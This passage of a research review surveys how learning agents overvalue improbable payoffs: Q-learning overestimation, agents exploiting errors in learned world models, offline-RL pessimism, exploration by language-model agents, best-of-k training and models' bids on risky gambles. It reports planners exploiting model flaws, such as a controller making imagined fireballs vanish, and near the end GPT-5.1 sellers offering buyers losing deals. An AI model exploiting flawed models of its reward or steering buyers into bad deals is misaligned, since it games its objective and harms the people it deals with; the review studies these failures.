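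Thrun and Schwartz also trained a simulated robot to reach a goal that gave a reward of 1. One type of neural network often overestimated values by 10 or more, although no route could earn more than 1.

In *Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt tested Q-learning on roulette. The learner could place any of 170 one-dollar bets, almost all of which lose about five cents on average, or leave the table for a payoff of zero. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every action, Q-learning's estimates of each bet's value ranged from $22.63 to $22.67, so a player who acted on them would never stop betting.

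The error lasted so long partly because this learner gave every past round equal weight. With its discount factor of 0.95, an overestimate shared by all the bets shrinks by only a fraction 0.05/n in round n, so more than half of it would remain after 100,000 rounds even without new errors. Giving recent rounds more weight brought the values down to about $9.60, still far too high.

Van Hasselt's solution keeps two sets of value estimates, learned from separate experiences. One set is used to select the action that looks best, and the other to estimate its value. A lucky result that made an action look good in the first set has no effect on the second, so in the example with 1,000 worthless options, the second set's estimate for the selected option would be zero on average. When the options differ in value, this method can underestimate the best one, because the first set may select the wrong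 action. It did not have this problem in roulette, where it approached the true values much faster than ordinary Q-learning.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) found that DQN, which combines Q-learning with a deep neural network, also overestimated values in all 49 Atari games they tested. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, DQN's scores fell as its estimates rose. Their alternative, Double DQN, raised the median score from 93.5 to 114.7 per cent of a human player's. Both learners scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, because more accurate values do not help a learner find a reward it has never seen.

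Double DQN uses an older copy of the same network as its second estimator, so the two estimators' errors remain correlated. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, trained two value functions instead. Their learner overestimated values less than Double DQN and beat it on 47 of 57 games.

Unlike a deliberately optimistic agent, which favours untested actions, Q-learning can overvalue a bet it has already tried 100,000 times.

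### Planning inside a learned model

Some agents learn a world model, which predicts the outcome of a sequence of actions, and then search for the sequence with the best predicted outcome. A search through thousands of sequences tends to find those whose payoff the model overestimates. Researchers call this model exploitation.

Errors in learned values and models are the closest counterpart of a long-shot hypothesis in trained systems, because they lead the agent to follow a specific action sequence towards a payoff that does not exist. But the agent does not treat the payoff as improbable. If a learned model of the lock wrongly predicts that one string in a million doubles the reward, a thorough search will find that string, and the agent will value it as if the prediction were certain.

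Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) ran a well-known early experiment of this kind in *World Models*. In their game, monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average score above 750 counts as solving the task.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play. One network learned to compress each image into 64 numbers, and a second learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller with 1,088 parameters entirely inside these predictions, which they called a dream. An evolutionary algorithm searched for settings that made the controller survive longer in the dream.

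In early runs, the agent found a way of moving that, in some games, stopped the imagined monsters from firing at all. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent could make it vanish with certain movements. The real game has no such trick. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that a policy of this kind usually leads to situations unlike the training data, where the model is wrong. The controller could also read the model's internal state, which made its flaws easier to find.

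Adding randomness to the model's predictions, controlled by a setting called temperature, made the model harder to exploit. The table shows average survival times.

| Temperature | Steps survived in the dream | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the agent was almost perfect in the dream but did slightly worse in the real game than random play, which survived 210 steps. At 0.10, the imagined monsters never fired whatever the agent did, so it had no need to find a special sequence, and the result is not a clean example of exploitation. The vanishing fireballs are a closer parallel to the lock. More randomness makes such tricks less reliable, but at 1.30 the dream was so difficult that the agent learned a more cautious and less successful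 strategy.

### When more planning makes plans worse

Recent planners still have this problem. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested world models released by other researchers. Their main planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the best predicted outcomes, samples new sequences similar to those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. After every round, they ran the planner's current plan in a simulator.

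In a task called Wall, the agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. The plans succeeded on 56 per cent of problems after 11 rounds, 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60, even though the model predicted better and better outcomes. After 30 rounds, the planner failed on 52 per cent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

The problem varied across the 13 combinations of model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tested. Seven stopped solving between 14 and 68 per cent of the problems they had solved at some point, and the other six stopped solving at most 8 per cent.

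Given one successful and one failed plan from the Wall task, the model's predicted outcomes identified the successful one only 51 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Limiting each action to the range in the training data reduced the loss on Wall from 52 to 37 per cent, but made no difference in a task where a robot arm moves a cube. The failed plans there mostly combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted. Entering a full string into the lock likewise combines familiar key presses into a new sequence.

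Tian and colleagues then added a check to the search. A small network infers from the predicted states how much movement must have taken place between them, and the planner penalises any plan whose actions do not add up to that movement. This raised success on Wall from 39 to 76 per cent. The bad plans on Wall exploited position labels in the training data that did not match the images, and a model retrained on corrected labels reached 82 per cent.

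Other researchers restrict the search. *Back on Track* (2026) samples actions close to those a robot would normally take, which reduces exploitation but does not eliminate it. *CriticJEPA* (2026) uses the model mainly to judge proposed plans and allows only short corrections to them.

Predicted reward can exceed actual reward for reasons other than the search. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), every planner overestimated reward by about 2 units or slightly more, with little difference between random sampling and more precise optimisation. The paper attributes this mainly to a value estimate whose training favours high values.

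*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines the problem. A model is exploitable if one policy ranks above another in the model but below it in the real environment. The paper proves that, for sufficiently large sets of policies, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies equally or ranks them all correctly. It also derives a planning horizon within which a model can avoid all but small ranking reversals.

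The theorem does not show how much reward an agent would lose. A model of the lock is exploitable in this sense if it ranks a useless 20-key string above a useless 19-key string, because typing the longer string actually gives up more reward. But an agent that stays at the lever loses nothing from this mistake.

### Learning from attempts and learning from records

An agent's wrong estimates do much less harm if it can test them. Suppose the agent with 1,000 worthless options also has a lever that it knows gives a reward of 0.5. If it can keep experimenting, it retries whichever option has the highest average until all the averages fall below 0.5. This takes about 890 further trials on average, and the agent forgoes about 445 units of reward that it could have had from the lever.

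An agent that learns only from recorded data cannot correct itself in this way. It keeps choosing the option that appears to yield 3.2 and gives up 500,000 units over a million steps.

The same difference can change what an agent should do even if its prior is right. In the earlier example, an option with an estimate of 3.2 had an expected value of 0.42. An agent that must choose permanently should take the lever, but one that can change its mind should try the option again, because another trial gives up only 0.08 on average and could help it find a payoff of 3 at every later step.

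In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of records. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, describes this as answering "what if" questions about actions that differ from those in the data. The search for higher reward draws the agent towards such actions. *Optimality Inductive Biases and Agnostic Guidelines for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) warns that value estimates can be arbitrarily wrong for actions far from the recorded ones.

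Good average accuracy is not enough to prevent this. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is accurate and well calibrated, the data come from randomly assigned treatments, and separate data are available for evaluation, yet the treatment the model ranks highest has no benefit. The optimiser has chosen from a region with very little data, where a large error hardly affects the model's average accuracy.

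Agents that can act in their environment can collect the missing data. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a planner trained inside a fixed model learned to rely on impossible grasps, because the model predicted that a cube would attach to a robot arm even when the gripper had missed it. The researchers ran the planner, added its failures to the training data, and retrained both the model and the planner. Success on the harder tasks rose from 66.6 to 84.8 per cent with one world model and from 83.4 to 88.6 per cent with another. The paper does not establish when the planner will start exploiting model errors again, and the method is suitable only where a failed attempt does no lasting damage.

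### What pessimism costs

The usual remedy is to lower an estimate when there is reason to distrust it. One method trains an ensemble of separate models and penalises plans on which they disagree. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) introduced TD3, an algorithm that learns two value estimates and uses the lower one. Other methods subtract a penalty for states unlike those in the training data. An ensemble offers little protection against an error that all its members share, and models trained on the same mislabelled data could easily share one.

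Pessimism also makes an agent reject good options. If the agent with 1,000 worthless options subtracts 3 from every estimate before comparing it with the lever, it leaves the lever only when an estimate exceeds 3.5. This lowers its chance of leaving from near certainty to 21 per cent. But if one option really were worth 3 per step, six times as much as the lever, its estimate would exceed 3.5 only 31 per cent of the time, so an agent with fixed data would usually miss it.

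*Adaptively Calibrated Critic Estimates for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that taking the lower of two value estimates prevents overestimation but can cause underestimation. *SQT* (2024) adds that an exploring agent that always maximises a pessimistic estimate concentrates its actions around one apparent best choice, which makes its exploration inefficient. If that choice only looks good because of an error, the agent may settle on it.

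One compromise is to limit how often the agent can depart from the data. *Budgeting Counterfactual for Offline RL* (Liu, Chaudhari and Fakoor, 2023) gives the agent a budget of such departures to use where they promise the most. The paper argues that errors from unfamiliar actions can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so a few departures are much safer than many. Its method outperformed the leading alternatives on a standard set of offline tasks. But a payoff that requires a long unfamiliar sequence needs a large budget. If the records from the lock contained only lever pulls, a budget of 19 departures would rule out every 20-key string, however likely one of them was to work.

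## Do language-model agents chase improbable payoffs?

Most controlled tests of exploration by language models use a bandit problem described in text. The prompt might describe five buttons and list every press so far with its reward, and the model chooses the next button. Its weights stay fixed, so it can learn only from the prompt. In these tests, models mostly explore too little. The tests provide little evidence about long-shot hypotheses, because each of five untried buttons has a one-in-five chance of being the best.

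### Bandit tests

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all models from 2023. In the harder version of the task, one of five buttons paid out 60 per cent of the time and the others 40 per cent. GPT-4 played 20 runs of 500 rounds each with the simplest prompt. In more than 60 per cent of these runs, it pressed the best button only a few times and then never again. An agent that spends 500 rounds on a wrong button gets about 100 fewer payouts than it would from the best one.

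In about half of its 100-round runs, GPT-4 with this prompt never pressed the best button in the last 50 rounds. A rule that always presses the button with the highest average so far also did this in about half of its runs. UCB and Thompson sampling did this in only 1 or 2 per cent of runs.

The only combination of model and prompt that explored well was GPT-4 with a hint to balance exploration and exploitation, a summary of each button's average reward, and instructions to reason step by step. Without the summary, GPT-4 never pressed the best button in the second half of the run in 12 per cent of runs, up from 3 per cent. With some prompts, when told to give a probability for each button, GPT-4 failed in the opposite way and kept pressing all five about equally often.

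Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, looked for the causes in Google's Gemma 2 models (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters). With ten buttons and 50 steps, the smallest model tried four buttons on average and the two larger ones tried 6.5. Without step-by-step reasoning, all three tried only 2.5. With 20 buttons, the largest models tried nine, but this was not clearly a mistake, because 50 steps are too few to learn much about 20 buttons and the larger models lost less reward than UCB did.

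In a more telling test, the largest model had to write out the UCB rule, calculate every button's score, and act on the result. Its calculations identified the correct button 87 per cent of the time, but in those cases it pressed that button only 21 per cent of the time. In 58 per cent of those cases, it pressed the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried.

Training on bandit rewards helped somewhat, raising the share of buttons the smallest model tried by 12 percentage points. Adding a bonus for each untried button raised that share from about 50 to 70 per cent. Having the model try every button once at the start helped most, and brought the largest model close to UCB. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), models trained on bandit rewards earned more than the untrained model over 300 rounds, but were more likely to abandon the best option for good.

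Tests from 2026 showed similar problems. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) found that the names of the options bias which ones models explore, and that models with 8 billion parameters explored too little. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), a model chose 50 times which of two other agents should do a task. Across 30 runs, the models usually settled on one agent within the first few rounds, often the worse one. More exploration may not be enough, since *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) found that agents regularly come across unexpected useful information and fail to use it. All these studies predate the strongest models of late 2026, which may explore better.

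### Posterior sampling with language models

Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, did not ask a model to work out its own exploration strategy. They used posterior sampling, a form of Thompson sampling that keeps one drawn hypothesis for a whole episode, and had language models carry out its steps:

1. One model reads a written summary of what the agent knows and how uncertain it is, and writes down one specific hypothesis about the environment.
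2. Another chooses the actions that would be best if that hypothesis were true.
3. After the episode, a third revises the summary to fit what happened.

None of the prompts tells a model to explore. The exploration comes from the variety of hypotheses that the first model writes.

One test gave the agent eight attempts to open a combination lock. The code had three different digits, which allows 720 codes. After each digit, the agent learned whether that digit was in the right place, elsewhere in the code, or absent. With GPT-4o in all three roles, the method found the code in fewer attempts than the other language-model agents tested. It also did best at the word game Wordle. These tasks are much easier than our lock example because every guess gives partial information. Without the hints, eight guesses would find the code about 1 per cent of the time.

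On the five-button bandit, the results depended on how randomly the first model wrote its hypotheses. At lower randomness settings, the model tended to favour whichever button had given a reward most often, so the agent explored too little. At a higher setting, the agent lost less reward over 100 rounds than ordinary Thompson sampling did, though this comparison used only 20 runs.

The method can also fail when its prior omits the true hypothesis. In a customer-service task, GPT-4o listed the possible causes of a customer's problem and gave each a probability. The list sometimes left out the true cause, and the method then had no way to find it. When Arumugam and Griffiths made sure that the list included the true cause, without marking it as the answer, the agent did far better than the other agents.

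The hardest test, RiverSwim, requires an agent to pass up a small reward for a larger one it has to discover. In the short version, the agent starts at the downstream end of a river with three positions. It can collect 0.005 there or try to swim upstream to a reward of 1. Each attempt to move upstream succeeds 35 per cent of the time. One rival agent gave up after failed attempts and took the small reward. Another did so in 60 per cent of its runs.

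Posterior sampling with GPT-4o also failed in most runs. The model sometimes misread probabilities and occasionally dropped an essential fact when it revised the summary. With o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length, the method did about as well as standard posterior sampling. It failed again when the river was one position longer. The hypotheses then often included nonexistent moves and rewards. Even when the hypothesis was accurate, the model that chose the actions often went for the small reward instead of making the long swim.

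Arumugam and Griffiths also tested a case like the card on the machine in the lock example. One of ten actions gave a reward of 1, and an eleventh gave a smaller reward whose value revealed which one. Posterior sampling never chose the eleventh action, just as Thompson sampling would never read the card. They also had language models estimate the expected regret and information gain of each action, as information-directed sampling requires. This agent took the revealing action immediately and the best one from then on. It also solved the combination lock faster than posterior sampling did.

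### Training for the best of k attempts

When developers train a language model on problems with checkable answers, they usually have it attempt each problem several times and train it to raise the average reward. Some newer methods train it to raise the best reward among k attempts instead. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

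pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

An approach that works 1 per cent of the time therefore works at least once in ten attempts about 9.6 per cent of the time. The objective also changes which improvements are most valuable:

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in ten | Gain from one more percentage point per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 8.7 points |
| 10% | 65.1% | 3.7 points |
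| 50% | 99.9% | 0.02 points |

Training on the average counts all three improvements equally, while training on the best of ten puts nearly all the weight on problems the model rarely solves. This weighting might help because, according to *POPE* (2026), improving on problems a model can already solve competes with learning to solve new ones, an effect called ray interference.

Max@k extends the idea to rewards that vary in size, where the preference for long shots is even clearer. Suppose one approach always earns 0.5, while another has a 1 per cent chance of earning 10 and otherwise earns nothing. The long shot earns only 0.1 on average, so ordinary training favours the safe approach. But the best of ten long shots earns about 0.96 on average, compared with 0.5 for the best of ten safe attempts. A model that mixes the two, picking the long shot about five times in six, does better still,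 with an average best result of 1.19, because its ten attempts usually include at least one safe one, which earns 0.5 even if every long shot fails.

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that training on the best result keeps a model's answers diverse and helps it solve more problems. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) derives a variant that can also learn from attempts by an earlier version of the model.

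One way to assign credit is by how much each attempt improves on the best of the others. If three attempts earn 3, 5 and 9, the last gets a credit of 4 and the others get none. Since no credit is negative, training would never directly discourage a poor attempt. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) proposes an estimate whose credits average zero, which should make training more stable.

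Favouring long shots makes sense when little is lost by failing and someone can recognise a success. A mathematician with a proof checker can throw away nine wrong proofs and keep the tenth. But if a person asks for a single answer, an approach that works 1 per cent of the time will give them a wrong one 99 times in 100. The objective also ignores what failed attempts use up. At the lock, ten attempts would mean giving up 100 units from the lever. And if the scoring is noisy, the best-scoring attempt's score tends to overstate its quality, an effect known as the optimiser's curse.

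Like a curious learner, a model trained this way has to come across a payoff before training can favour the approach that produced it. If an approach works once in a million attempts, only about one in 100,000 groups of ten attempts will contain a success.

### Gambles with improbable prizes

We found no test in which a person or another agent offers a language model a single vast payoff at a tiny probability, as in Pascal's mugging. The closest test uses the St Petersburg gamble. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026), Huang, Chen and colleagues asked 28 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, for the most they would pay to play. The prizes were $2, $4, $8 and so on, each half as likely as the one before, so the expected payout was infinite.

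Almost all of the 28 models bid a modest sum. The median bid was $10 with some randomness in the models' answers and $20 with as little randomness as possible. Only two or three models bid an infinite amount.

The models stopped showing what looked like human caution when Huang and colleagues limited the game to 20 tosses, which lowers the expected payout to $21. At least 25 of the 28 models then bid that amount. With some randomness in the answers, the typical bid rose from $10 to $21, although the shorter game can never pay more than the original. A bid of $21 gives full weight to a one-in-a-million chance of winning about $1 million, so these models were not ignoring small probabilities.

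Some models made much riskier bids when the prompt included how much money they had. When told they had either $100 or $10,000, 13 of the 28 models bid nearly all of it for a single game. The chance of coming out ahead is one in 64 for a player who pays $100 and one in 8,192 for a player who pays $10,000. In another version, the models had $10,000 for 100 games, and about half bid the full $100 per game. That bid gives a player less than a 2 per cent chance of getting the $10,000 back.

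Asking the models to imagine being human made this kind of bidding somewhat less common, but most responses still fell into the same category. The money was hypothetical, and most models had to answer with a number without reasoning first. Some may have treated the question as a textbook exercise, so their bids may not show what an agent would do with a real budget.

Tests with smaller prizes give mixed results. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that models in a betting task acted as if unlikely events were even less likely than they were. In *Heuristics when LLMs play a betting game*, a small informal test, kosti varied the payout of an unlikely bet. Most models stayed with the safe bet when they answered without reasoning, although they could estimate the unlikely bet's probability fairly well when asked. *An analysis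 of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) reports that OpenAI models also preferred the less variable option when options had equal expected value.

Instructions can shift this preference. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) let six smaller models either stop playing or choose among three gambles that all lost money on average. When the prompt asked the models to set their own profit goals, the share choosing the most variable gamble rose from 26–32 per cent to 38–42 per cent. That gamble had the same expected loss as the least variable one, so the extra risk brought no average gain. Bankruptcies also rose, from 19 to 36 per cent of games. Telling the models to maximise their reward had no such effect.

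Research on offers between agents has covered only ordinary deals. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), sellers run by GPT-5.1 regularly offered deals that would lose the buyer money on average. The buyers, also language models, seemed to decide mainly by price, which allowed widespread fraud. Models did better as advisers in *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026). Across 3,360 conversations about legitimate, risky and fraudulent investments, seven models warned of fraud more consistently than ordinary people in the same role, but the models had no money of their own at stake.
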